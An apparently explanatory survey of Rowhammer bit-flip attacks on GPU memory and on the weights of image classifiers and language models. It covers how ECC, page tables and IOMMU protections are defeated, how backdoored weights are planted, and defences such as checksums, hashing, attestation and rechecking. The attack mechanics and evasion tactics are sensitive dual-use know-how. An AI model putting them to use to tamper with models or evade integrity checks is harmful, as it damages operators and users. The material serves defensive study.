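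CoarseHammer, an attack on quantized image classifiers by Abumandour and colleagues (2026), uses another way to avoid needing to know the parameters. It targets the biases and similar values that quantization leaves in higher precision. If one of these floating-point values is below 2 in magnitude, flipping its top exponent bit makes it much larger, so an attacker who knows where the values are stored can predict the damage without reading them. SBFA's results suggest that int8 language models have the same weakness, because a single flip succeeded in every case tested once the attack could also target the remaining floating-point values. A defender who quantizes or binarizes the weights has to protect these values separately.

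Bit flips that damage a language model would probably also damage a vision-language model built from it. Developers commonly make a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to an existing language model, so the two share many weights, though further training sometimes changes them slightly. An attacker who has searched a popular public language model for damaging flips may therefore already have a list of bits to try in vision-language models derived from it.

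## Bringing bit flips to GPU memory

Most of the Rowhammer experiments so far flipped bits in main memory, which serves a computer's central processor. Large networks usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory chips. PrisonBreak flipped bits in GPU memory using GPUHammer, a method three researchers at the University of Toronto published in 2025.

### Why graphics memory looked harder to attack

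The Toronto team attacked Nvidia's RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. GDDR6 is a kind of DRAM designed to move large amounts of data quickly, and its cells lose charge like those of any other DRAM. But *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes several obstacles to hammering GDDR6.

An attacker has to keep switching between rows in one bank, and so needs to know which addresses share a bank. Researchers had already worked out this mapping for many CPUs, where privileged software can see physical addresses. Nvidia keeps the memory layout of its GPUs secret and hides the physical addresses even from administrators.

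An attacker also has little time to hammer a row before the memory refreshes it. A read from graphics memory takes about 300 nanoseconds, roughly four times as long as one from main memory. The team found that the A6000 refreshes every row within 22 milliseconds, compared with 64 milliseconds for the memory that Kim and colleagues hammered in 2014. A program that makes its reads one after another can open rows only about 100,000 times in 22 milliseconds.

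The chips also have a built-in defence called target row refresh, which tracks the rows that open most often and recharges their neighbours early. The tracker in GDDR6 has room for only 16 rows, so an attacker can overload it by opening many decoy rows. But the decoys leave fewer openings for each row. If 24 rows share 100,000 openings, each gets about 4,200, and even the weakest cells on the A6000 needed about 12,000 to flip.

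Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout by timing pairs of reads. Switching between two addresses takes longer if they are in different rows of the same bank, because the bank has to close one row before opening the other. To hammer faster, they ran many threads in parallel, as GPUs are designed to do. This came close to the hardware's limit of 500,000 row openings per refresh period, or at most about 21,000 per row when hammering 24 rows. They also synchronised the hammering with the refresh commands, so that the built-in defence repeatedly failed to protect the row under attack.

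### Eight flips and five ruined classifiers

Hammering four banks of one A6000 produced eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank. These were enough to damage a neural network, because flipping the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight makes the weight enormous. Lin and colleagues attacked five image classifiers trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and Inception-v3). They report on the project's website that a single flip reduced the accuracy of all five to below 1 per cent, in one case from about 80 to 0.1 per cent. The result does not predict how 8-bit networks would respond, since most single flips in those networks have no effect.

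Like PrisonBreak's test, the attack assumes that the attacker and victim share a GPU and that error correction is off. Some cloud systems let customers take turns on one GPU, and one customer's data can stay in the GPU's memory while another's program runs. The attacker needs no special privileges but, as with attacks on main memory, must find weak cells by templating and get the victim's weights stored on one.

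The team found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data-centre card that uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a different type of DRAM.

### From one flip to the whole machine

Three teams presented stronger attacks at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They flipped bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in weights, much as Seaborn and Dullien had done with page tables on a Linux computer.

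Each entry in these tables holds the number of a page of memory that a program may read and write. Suppose an entry gives the attacker's program access to page 20, or 10100 in binary. Flipping the bit worth 4 changes the number to 16, or 10000. If the attacker has arranged for page 16 to hold another of the program's page tables, the program can now edit that table as if it were ordinary data. It can then point the table's entries at any page on the card, including pages that belong to other customers.

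Hu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *GDDRHammer*, extended this to the host computer's memory. A page-table entry also has a field that specifies whether the page is in the card's memory or the host's. By editing that field, an ordinary GPU program gained read and write access to all of the host's memory. The team hammered the rows on both sides of each victim row and counted an average of 129 flips per bank. They tested 25 cards and found that nearly all the A6000s among them were vulnerable.

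In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the page directory, the higher-level table that points to the page tables. According to Tom's Hardware, they produced 202 bit flips on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card.

Both attacks reach the host only if its input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) is off. This unit limits which parts of main memory a device such as a graphics card can access. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that the IOMMU is off by default in BIOS settings, the computer's start-up configuration.

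*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that works even when the IOMMU is on. The IOMMU has to let the card write to some memory that the card shares with Nvidia's driver, the software that operates the card from the host. After taking over the card's page tables, the attacker corrupts data in this shared memory and triggers bugs in the driver. The driver runs with high privileges, so the attacker gets a root shell, which gives full control of the host.

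A later comparison by the Toronto team gives the following flip counts for an A6000. Its count for GDDRHammer is lower than the 129 flips reported in the GDDRHammer paper.

| Attack | Flips per bank | What the attacker gained | Works with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 2.0 | a ruined classifier | not tested against the host |
| GeForge | 2.2 | control of the host | no |
| GPUBreach | 5.6 | control of the host | yes |
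| GDDRHammer | 94.8 | all of the host's memory | no |

### What page-table attacks do to the threat model

An attacker who can corrupt a page table needs only one suitable bit flip. Unlike in attacks on the weights, the choice of bit doesn't depend on the model. In the page table entries that the Toronto team later attacked, flipping any of 25 bits out of 128 could be useful.

Once attackers can write anywhere in the card's memory, they no longer have to search for the most damaging bits. They can replace all the weights with those of a fine-tuned version of the network that contains a backdoor, or leave the weights alone and change the program that uses them. Binarized weights and other network formats that resist bit flips don't help against an attacker who can write any value.

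Infosecurity Magazine's *GPU Rowhammer Attack Enables Privilege Escalation and Full System Compromise* reports that GPUBreach could also extract a language model's weights from graphics memory under certain conditions. An attacker who doesn't know a private model's weights in advance could therefore copy them, prepare a change offline and write it back.

This weakens the distinction between partial access and full system access. An attacker who starts with a few unreliable bit flips may end up with administrator access, and can then change the network however they choose. Careful bit selection still matters when the attacker can flip bits in the weights but not in the page tables, or when the operator has blocked the ways to get from the page tables to the host.

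### How error correction treats one, two and three errors

Nvidia responded to GPUHammer in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), according to The Hacker News (2025). Professional cards such as the A6000 support a form of ECC that corrects any single wrong bit in a word and detects any two.

The simplest code with these properties stores one bit as four copies. Only 0000 and 1111 are valid. Suppose the memory holds 0000.

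- One flip gives 0001. This is one step from 0000 and three from 1111, so the decoder restores 0000.
- Two flips give 0011, which is equally far from both valid words. The decoder knows that something is wrong but can't tell which word was stored, so it reports an error.
- Three flips give 0111. This is only one step from 1111, so the decoder "corrects" it to 1111 and reports a successful repair.

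If three bits flip, the decoder flips a fourth and returns wrong data without a warning. Real codes protect many bits at once and need far less extra storage, but they have the same weakness because their valid words can also differ in only four places.

Nvidia doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses. The Toronto team's experiments suggest that the A6000 protects each 16-byte word, enough for eight FP16 weights, with one byte of check bits. But eight check bits can correct every single-bit error and detect every double-bit error for at most 120 data bits, and 16 bytes hold 128, so the real scheme must differ in some detail.

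Turning on ECC was reasonable advice in 2025. If $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ words, the expected number of pairs in the same word is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}$$

The four banks in the GPUHammer test hold about 33.6 million words. With eight flips, the chance that any two share a word is less than one in a million. All eight were single errors, which ECC would have corrected. This protection could fail if there were many more flips, because a thousand times as many flips produce a million times as many double errors.

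### GPUThor

In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) greatly increased the number of flips. Earlier GPU attacks had opened decoy rows about as often as the rows next to the victim, so most of the hammering was wasted. The best attacks on main memory concentrate on the rows next to the victim, but attempts to do this in graphics memory had failed because GPUs merge repeated requests for the same row. The team found a way to keep the requests separate. They also found that target row refresh acts only about once every 72 refresh commands, not at every one as earlier work had assumed. This let them open the decoys less often and the rows next to the victim 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer did.

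They tested four Nvidia workstation cards of the Ampere generation with ECC off, hammering four banks on each for 24 hours per bank.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte | Words with two flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 73,000 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,000 | 15 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 378,000 | 306 |
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,000 | 53 |

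The A5000's rate is close to the 550,000 flips per gigabyte of Blacksmith, one of the strongest attacks on main memory. The number of double errors on each card is about what the formula predicts from chance, which is 49 for the A6000 and 265 for the A5000. An attacker with enough flips therefore doesn't need a special technique to put two in one word. The A5000 also had two words with three flips.

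With ECC off, taking over a host with an A6000 took 1.1 minutes, including the search for usable flips. The same exploit took 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's pattern.

### What happened with error correction on

The team could test ECC only on the A6000, the one card they owned. They rented the other three from a provider that had left ECC off and didn't let customers turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports a takeover with ECC on for all four cards, but the paper demonstrates it only for the A6000.

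Hammering four banks of the A6000 caused 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, or about one an hour. Each error stops every program on the card until someone resets the card. If a reset takes 0.3 hours, as one study of cloud GPUs found, an attacker could keep the card out of service for about 23 per cent of the time. The card also retires a damaged row after each error. After the ninth error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach, the card runs out of spare rows and flags itself as defective. The team points out that dishonest owners could use this to claim free replacements.

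Three bits flipped in one word. As in the four-bit example, ECC changed a fourth bit, recorded a successful correction and let the program continue. The team used this error to corrupt a page table. Combined with GPUBreach's attack on the driver, the corrupted page table gave them full control of the host with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

They also found a use for double errors. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop running programs after it detects one, and the programs can use the corrupted data until then. Of the 94 errors, 26 changed a page number in a way that suited the attack. By preparing the other page table in advance, the attacker can give their own process root privileges in under a millisecond. The process keeps those privileges after the GPU program ends. This method works only with the IOMMU off.

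Takeover is much slower with ECC on. Finding suitable errors without triggering them took about four days, although the attack then took less than two minutes. The team also assumed that the attacker was the card's only user and already knew where the host stores the process's privileges.

ECC still blocks nearly all direct attacks on weights. It corrects a single flip, and a double error stops the model within 10 milliseconds. To change a weight silently, an attacker needs three flips in the same 16-byte word, and ECC then alters a fourth bit that the attacker may not want changed. The A6000 test found one such word in the roughly 1 per cent of the card's memory that it covered. To tamper with a network on a protected card, an attacker would do better to go through the page tables.

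### Nvidia's response

The team told Nvidia about GPUThor on 29 April 2026, and also informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Nvidia asked them to keep it confidential until 25 August and published a security notice that month. According to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing resources for research, Nvidia still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU. It also advises customers to watch for memory errors, review how they share cards and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. A driver update can't fully solve the problem, because the weakness is in the memory chips.

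The researchers scheduled their presentation for the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in The Hague from 15 to 19 November 2026. According to The Next Web, they planned to publish the attack code on 15 November. Publishing the code makes the attack easier to repeat, both for operators who want to test their own cards and for attackers.

### Which cards have flipped

The strongest argument in the manufacturers' favour is that most of the cards confirmed to be vulnerable are workstation models. In *GPUThor*, Lin and colleagues also tried the attack on other cards they could rent, including the A10, the L4, the L40, the RTX 4090 and several workstation cards from the later Ada generation. None produced a flip, and neither did the A30, a data-centre card with HBM. CyberInsider (2026) reports that Nvidia makes a similar point about the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested.

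These negative results are limited. The team tested one gigabyte of memory on each card, with a pattern developed for Ampere cards with GDDR6. Other cards may have a different version of target row refresh, which would need a different pattern. HBM isn't immune in principle, since researchers with special test equipment have flipped bits in HBM2 chips after about 20,000 row openings. GDDR6 looked highly resistant in 2025, when the best attack found two flips per bank on an A6000. A year later, researchers found more than 14,000 flips on the same model of card.

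Newer data-centre cards such as the H100 have another layer of error correction inside the memory chips. The Toronto team expects it to hide single flips but not to stop multiple ones. Their list of tested cards doesn't include an H100 or any card from the later Blackwell generation. They also argue that triple errors could give an attacker control of an A100, because its error correction has the same limits, but they found no flips on the A100 they tested in 2025.

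The largest language models usually run on data-centre cards with HBM, and nobody has yet demonstrated these attacks on those cards. Smaller models often run on workstation cards, though.

### Whether attackers can get onto the card

An attacker also needs to run a program on the victim's card, which is possible when customers share GPUs. Google's cloud, for example, supports time-sharing of GPUs, and some newer services divide one card among several customers at once. Sharing is less likely for a large model. A model with 70 billion FP16 weights needs 140 gigabytes for the weights alone, nearly three times the A6000's memory, so it fills several cards and leaves little room for another customer.

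Page-table attacks threaten even a machine with a single user if that user runs untrusted code, such as a package downloaded for a training script. The code starts with ordinary privileges and can gain control of the host, including any model stored there.

Sceptics can reply that someone who can already run code on a machine often has easier ways to take it over. In *GPUThor*, an article for the security company Kaspersky, Root (2026) calls the attack partially effective and attacks of this kind largely theoretical. Nvidia says the risk depends on the memory chips, the system's design and its settings, and a properly configured IOMMU can, it says, block or greatly limit the route to the host. The one demonstrated way around the IOMMU depends on driver bugs, which Nvidia can fix, unlike the memory.

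No published account of these five attacks describes a victim outside the laboratory. The Toronto team used its own cards and rented machines that it controlled. Where ECC is off, the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none have occurred, because a flipped bit leaves no error record and the damage to a model could be mistaken for a software fault.

The sceptics' view applies better to a protected data-centre card than to an Ampere workstation card with ECC off. An ordinary program can take control of the workstation card's memory in about a minute, and some providers still rent out such cards with ECC off. A weight attack is a practical risk for an operator who runs other people's code on them.

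## Detecting changed weights and defending a compromised machine

An operator who can't rule out an attack on the memory or the model file can still try to detect changes to the weights. The checks that could reveal a change depend on the stage the model has reached.

The weights are supposed to change at every step of training, so there is no fixed copy to compare them against. If an insider edits them between two steps, the resulting file looks like any other. A developer can save the weights at intervals, rerun some of the intervals later and check whether the results match. Rerunning a random tenth of the intervals adds a tenth to the computation needed for training and has a one in ten chance of catching a single tampered interval. Rounding differences between runs complicate the comparison. Rerunning also misses an insider who altered the data or the training code, because the rerun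 uses the same altered data or code and produces the same result.

Once training ends, the weights should stay the same, and the developer can record a fingerprint of them for later checks.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short number. A toy version multiplies each weight by its position, adds the results and keeps the remainder after division by 33. For the weights 5, −3 and 9, the sum is $5-6+27=26$, so the hash is 26. If an attacker flips the top bit of the first weight, it becomes −123, the sum becomes −102 and the hash becomes 30. But an attacker could add 33 to the first weight without changing the hash. SHA-256, a standard hash, has $2^{256}$ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share one.

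An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash defeats this check. A digital signature prevents that by tying the hash to a secret key. In RSA, a long-established scheme, the developer raises the hash to a secret power, divides by a public number and keeps the remainder as the signature. If the hash is 26, the secret power is 7 and the public number is 33, the signature is 5, because $26^7$ leaves a remainder of 5 after division by 33. Anyone can check the signature by cubing it, since $5^3=125$ leaves a remainder of 26, which matches the hash. The attacker's file has the hash 30, so this signature doesn't match it, and the attacker can't make a new one without the secret power. They could guess that power when the public number is as small as 33, so real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long.

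A language model usually comes as many files, and a signature has to cover all of them. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file, lists the hashes and signs the list. Nvidia began signing the models in its own catalogue that year. Signing only helps users who check the signature. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a signed model also has to sign the new version themselves.

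A valid signature shows that the holder of the key issued the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the contents are harmless, because a dishonest supplier or someone who steals the key can sign a model that contains a backdoor. Inspecting the weights may not reveal a backdoor either, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for some networks, no efficient test can find it.

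### Why a check at loading misses changes in memory

Rowhammer changes the copy of the weights in memory, while the file on disk keeps its valid signature. The operator could hash the copy in memory repeatedly, but a machine that hashes 10 gigabytes a second needs 14 seconds for each pass over a 140-gigabyte model, and the hashing competes with the model for memory access. An attacker who flips a bit just after it has been hashed also has until the next pass to exploit the change. Runtime defences therefore use faster checks, and some run them each time the processor fetches weights.

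### Checksums on groups of weights

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, designed such a check for 8-bit image classifiers. Progressive bit search prefers top bits, which made up all 1,000 flips they recorded in a ResNet-20 and 913 of 1,000 in a ResNet-18. RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups, adds up each group to get a sum $M$, and stores two bits:

$$S_A=\lfloor M/256\rfloor \bmod 2,\qquad S_B=\lfloor M/128\rfloor \bmod 2$$

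The half-brackets mean rounding down. Flipping one top bit changes $M$ by 128, which always changes $S_B$. Two flips in the same direction change $M$ by 256, which changes $S_A$ but not $S_B$. Two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave $M$ unchanged. For example, the weights 5, −3 and 9 sum to 11. Flipping the top bits of the first two gives −123 and 125, and the sum is still 11.

To prevent this, RADAR uses a secret key to reverse the sign of some weights before adding them. If the key reverses the second weight's sign, the sum goes from $5+3+9=17$ to $-123-125+9=-239$, so $S_A$ changes. RADAR also builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer, so that an attacker can't tell which ones share a group.

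In tests on a ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips. With 512 weights per group, the stored bits took up 5.6 kilobytes and the check added 1.8 per cent to the running time in a simulation. A standard error-detecting code needed 36.4 kilobytes and added about 10 per cent to the running time.

When RADAR detects a corrupted group of weights, it sets the whole group to zero, which does little harm because most weights are small. Ten bit flips had lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.2 per cent, and zeroing raised it to 60.7 per cent with groups of 512 weights or 66.3 per cent with groups of 128. The paper's abstract gives the recovered accuracy as above 69 per cent, but the detailed results don't support that figure.

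Li and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the method but not the key or the grouping, can't reach memory on the processor chip, and can't alter the operating system's core. An attacker who avoids the top bits needs about 30 flips of the next bit down in a ResNet-20, compared with 10 flips of the top bit. Storing a third bit catches flips of the next bit down too.

### Hashes of selected layers

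Javaheripi and Koushanfar (2021), in *HASHTAG*, compute one 8-bit hash for a whole layer. Their method starts with a table $T$ that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in random order, and it updates the hash $h$ with each weight $x$:

$$h\leftarrow T[h\oplus x]$$

The symbol $\oplus$ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. A version with 2-bit numbers might use the table $T=(2,0,3,1)$, whose entries are numbered from 0. Starting from $h=0$, the weights 1 and 3 give $T[1]=0$ and then $T[3]=1$, so the hash is 1. If an attacker changes the first weight to 2, the steps are $T[2]=3$ and $T[0]=2$, so the hash is 2. Changing a single weight always changes the final hash, because no two table entries are equal. An attacker who changes both weights avoids detection only if the second change restores the original hash, as changing the second weight to 0 does here. Only one of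 the four possible values for the second weight does this, or one of 256 with 8-bit numbers.

HASHTAG saves time by hashing only the layers most likely to be attacked. It scores each weight $p$ by $(p\,\partial L/\partial p)^2$, which estimates how much reversing the weight's sign would change the loss, and ranks layers by the average of their five highest scores. Javaheripi and Koushanfar ran progressive bit search 50 times on each of six image classifiers, and hashing between one and five layers was enough to detect every attack. There were no false alarms because an unchanged layer always has the same hash. The hashes and tables needed at most 1.3 kilobytes, and the check took less than 1 per cent of the network's running time on a small GPU.

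The perfect score comes from tests in which the attack did not try to avoid the hashed layers, even though the paper's threat model assumes the attacker knows which layers these are. Avoiding them may take little extra effort, since T-BFA still worked when it could not change its preferred layer. Hashing every layer prevents this evasion, but the overhead grows with the size of the model.

### Decoys and activation monitors

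*NeuroPots* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2023) is designed to draw attackers to weights that the defender monitors. A weight's gradient is proportional to the activation it multiplies, so enlarging a neuron's activations makes its outgoing weights look like attractive targets. NeuroPots creates such neurons, checks their outgoing weights with checksums and restores them from a secure copy after an attack. *BitFlipScope* (Karamat, Saif and Chamon, 2025) reports that NeuroPots can bring accuracy back to 90 per cent. The decoys only work on attackers who follow gradients. Someone who flips large weights without computing gradients, as Galil and colleagues did, has no particular reason to hit them.

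Karamat and colleagues also describe LM-Fix, which feeds a language model a fixed test input and compares the final layer's output with a stored result. It needs up to 5 per cent more memory. It misses bit flips that have little effect on the output for the test input, and an attacker who knows that input can look for flips that change the output only for other inputs.

*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes monitoring the model during ordinary requests. Counters added to the AI chip would record statistics about each layer's activations, such as the share close to zero. A small classifier, trained on runs of clean and attacked models, would then classify the statistics as normal or abnormal.

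| Type of change or model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent bits | 95–98% |
| Sign bits | 90–93% |
| Fraction bits | 70–75% |
| One random flip in an image model | 91% |
| Language models | 74–95% |

Unlike a hash, the classifier can raise an alarm when nothing has changed. In the tests with one to eight random flips, it did so 3 to 4 per cent of the time. If that rate held for each request, a service with a million requests a day would get at least 30,000 false alarms, so an operator would have to look for a pattern across many requests.

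Rahaman and colleagues estimate that the monitor would add less than 3 per cent to the chip's energy use, less than 4 per cent to its area and about 10 per cent to response time. These estimates are based on the design of a small circuit, but the detection rates come from a much larger combination of classifiers running in software, so the circuit may have a lower detection rate.

The attacker in the threat model knows the weights and the monitor's design, and can flip bits in main memory. The monitor's own data fits into a few kilobytes of on-chip memory, which is safe from Rowhammer because it uses a different kind of cell. However, an attacker who takes over the chip's trusted firmware can reconfigure the monitor.

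### Repairing a damaged model

An operator with a clean copy can reload it. BARE-AI is meant for devices that don't keep one. It stores only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of each layer's weights, and when a layer looks faulty it resets to $\mu$ every weight $w$ for which

$$\left|\frac{w-\mu}{\sigma}\right|$$

is above a threshold. With $\mu=0$ and $\sigma=0.1$, a weight that a bit flip has moved from 0.05 to −1.23 has a score of 12.3 and becomes zero, which is close to its original value.

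After 15 flips cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8 to 0.1 per cent, this repair raised it to 67.4 per cent. The repair did little for language models. Llama-3.2-1B's score fell from 67 to 22 per cent after 100 flips, and the repair raised it only to 27 per cent.

Sign flips are also hard to repair this way. If an attacker changes a weight from 0.9 to −0.9, its score stays at 9, so the filter would zero it either way. After 100 sign flips, the repair raised a ResNet-18's accuracy only from 29.3 to 46.9 per cent, compared with 93.1 per cent originally. That is hard to reconcile with another table in the same paper, which lists a recovery of 94.1 per cent for a ResNet-18 with the same accuracy after the attack. SBFA's flips stay within the layer's normal range, so they would probably escape the filter.

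BitFlipScope looks for the damaged part of a language model. Without a clean copy, it multiplies what one block of layers adds to the activations by a factor $\alpha$, measures the loss on some text, and repeats this for eight values of $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 1.4. The block's score is

$$\sum_\alpha\big|L(\alpha)-L(1)\big|$$

BitFlipScope looks for a corrupted block by scaling each block's contribution up and down, which should change the loss much more for a corrupted block than for a healthy one. It then reduces the corrupted block's contribution, which also suppresses whatever the block was still doing correctly. A model with 32 blocks needs 256 loss measurements, too many to run with every request, so BitFlipScope is suited to diagnosis after something has gone wrong.

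When a clean copy of the model is available, BitFlipScope compares its activations with the damaged model's to find the faulty block, then uses hashes to find the altered weights. Karamat and colleagues argue that reloading a very large model can be slow and that saved copies may also be damaged. Against a deliberate attack, reloading a verified copy is still safer because it removes changes that the search might have missed. Locating the damage is useful for finding out what the attacker did.

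### Parts of the model that nobody checks

Most of these defences monitor the quantized weights, but CoarseHammer attacks the biases and similar values that stay at higher precision. Abumandour and colleagues argue that it would evade RADAR, HASHTAG and NeuroPots, but they didn't test this. They tested two other defences. Limiting the range of activations made no difference, because 8-bit networks already limit it. DeepDyve, which compares the network's answers with those of a smaller one, flagged more than 96 per cent of inputs after the attack but couldn't restore the right answers.

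A defender can fix this weakness by hashing the other stored values as well as the 8-bit weights. In the image classifiers Abumandour and colleagues tested, the 8-bit weights made up at least 90 per cent of the stored bits, so hashing the rest would add at most about a ninth to the work.

An attacker can also ruin a model without changing any of its parameters. Some companies use a compiler to turn a network into a standalone program, with the weights in one section and the instructions for using them in another. In *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits*, Chen, Liu and colleagues flipped bits in the instructions. One flip made the program write its results two bytes away from the correct location. When the program later read from the correct location, it combined parts of two numbers and got about 169 million instead of 0.69. Another flip altered a check that stops surplus threads, and all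 the threads stopped without computing anything.

The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights, because programs compiled from the same architecture share most of their instructions. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks with the victim's architecture on made-up data, compiled them and looked for bits that did harm when flipped in all ten. About 70 per cent of these bits also worked on the victim's program, compared with 2 per cent of randomly chosen bits. The search took 41 hours on average, but an attacker needs to do it only once per architecture.

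They then attacked nine compiled image classifiers on a computer with DDR4 memory, five times each. An average of 1.4 bit flips reduced accuracy to about the level of random guessing, and no program crashed. Quantized networks needed at most 1.6 flips on average. The memory had about 8 flippable bits per million, well below the DDR4 median of 33, so the attack doesn't depend on unusually weak memory.

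A check that covers only the weights misses an attack that changes the compiled program's instructions. If the compiler builds the check into the same program, the attacker can damage the check too. But the instructions don't change during normal use, so a defender can in principle hash them just like the weights. In *BitShield*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) proposed what they describe as the first defence for compiled networks. According to Duan and colleagues, it detects bit flips in both the data and the code. Abumandour and colleagues note that it doesn't cover models that run in general-purpose software such as PyTorch.

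### When the attacker controls the machine

All these runtime checks assume that the attacker can't interfere with the checker. An administrator, or an intruder with the same rights, can replace the stored hashes with those of the altered model, switch off the alarm, or show the checker a clean copy of the weights while the service runs the altered ones. A more accurate check on the same machine doesn't help, because the attacker can falsify its result.

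Trusted hardware is meant to keep the check out of the administrator's reach. A trusted execution environment is an area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. PARDEF reorders a network's weights with secret keys and stores the keys in a trusted execution environment, so that an attacker who can read and change everything outside it can't get them.

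Remote attestation lets a verifier on another machine check what such an area contains. The verifier sends a random number. The processor hashes the program and weights loaded into the protected area, then signs the hash and the random number with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. Large models also need this protection on the graphics card, and Nvidia has offered it on data-centre cards since the H100.

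Attestation can show that a genuine chip loaded a particular model, even when the administrator is hostile. It covers only the moment of measurement, so a later bit flip in memory can go unnoticed unless the hardware also checks the memory. Attestation also depends on the security of the chip's firmware and keys, and an administrator may have physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from Intel and AMD servers by intercepting traffic between the processor and its memory.

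A second organisation can also check the answers. Suppose it runs a verified copy on its own machines and recomputes a random share $q$ of real requests, and the altered weights change a share $p$ of the answers. After $n$ requests, the chance of having caught at least one wrong answer is

$$1-(1-pq)^n$$

If a backdoor affects one request in 10,000 and the verifier rechecks 1 per cent of requests at random, the chance that it rechecks at least one affected request is 63 per cent after a million requests and over 99.9 per cent after ten million. The verifier has to get the answers from users or from the network, because an administrator could falsify the machine's own records. It also has to reproduce any random sampling used to generate the answers and allow for rounding differences. Fixed test questions take less computation, but they rarely contain the trigger, and the attacker can learn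 to recognise them and answer them from a clean copy of the model.

### Protecting weights from theft and from alteration

Official advice covers both theft and alteration of weights, but the best-known work is mostly about theft. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security against increasingly capable attackers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published the same year by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, gives more attention to alteration. It advises operators to verify signatures and checksums, and to keep hashes and encrypted copies of each release in a tamper-proof place.

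Restricting access to the weights helps against both theft and tampering, but other measures help against only one. A limit on outgoing data can slow or expose the theft of a 140-gigabyte model. It doesn't help against tampering, which may need only a small change made on the machine itself. The single-neuron backdoor in Llama-3.2-1B took up about 12 kilobytes at 16 bits per weight, and no data had to leave the machine. A hash can reveal this change, but it can't show whether someone has copied the file.

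### Documented incidents

The best-known insider case happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, the company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with a research project's model training. It said that its commercial projects and large language models were unaffected, and that online reports of damage to more than 8,000 graphics processors and millions of dollars in losses were greatly exaggerated. According to Chinese press reports, it later sued the former intern for 8 million yuan.

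The ByteDance intern's interference was an attack on a model in a broad sense, because disrupting a training run affects the weights it produces. But ByteDance didn't say that anyone had edited trained weights, and the detailed accounts of the intern's methods came from unconfirmed posts online. A signature check at release would not have helped, because the interference happened before there was a finished model to sign.

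In May 2025 xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to its chatbot Grok, which had begun bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The change was to the system prompt, so hashing the weights would not have detected it. An insider who can edit the prompt can change a model's behaviour more easily that way than by flipping bits or fine-tuning.

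In a 2023 demonstration, the security company Mithril Security used ROME to change a fact in the open model GPT-J and uploaded the result to Hugging Face, a public download site, under a name that closely resembled the original developer's. Duan and colleagues write that malicious models, including some with backdoored parameters, have already appeared in public repositories. However, a malicious upload does not prove that anyone was harmed, and none of the three incidents above involved a confirmed attack on the weights of a model in service.

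### Which defence withstands which access

The table covers tampering with another party's model after the defender has made a trusted reference copy.

| Defence | Bit flips in memory | Replaced or edited model file | Full system access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECC | corrects single flips and detects double ones, but can miss three in one word | no protection | no protection |
| Binarized weights | attacker needs more flips | no protection | no protection |
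| Hash or signature check at loading | no protection | detects any change, if the hash or key is authentic | attacker can disable the check |
| RADAR | detects most flips of top weight bits | detects large changes | attacker can disable the check |
| HASHTAG | detects flips in the hashed layers | detects changes in the hashed layers | attacker can disable the check |
| NeuroPots | detects attacks that follow gradients to the decoys | detects changes to the decoys | attacker can disable the check |
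| BARE-AI | detects most flips with large effects | not tested | depends on intact firmware |
| BitFlipScope | locates damage afterwards | locates damage best with a clean copy | attacker can falsify the diagnosis |
| PARDEF | no protection | makes chosen changes less effective | protects only its secret keys |
| Hashing all parameters and code at runtime | detects any change, after a delay | detects any change | attacker can disable the check |
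| Trusted hardware with remote attestation | can miss flips after measurement | detects any change | works unless the attacker breaks the hardware or firmware |
| Rechecking answers on separate machines | detects changes that affect sampled answers | detects changes that affect sampled answers | works if the attacker can't falsify the answers the verifier sees |
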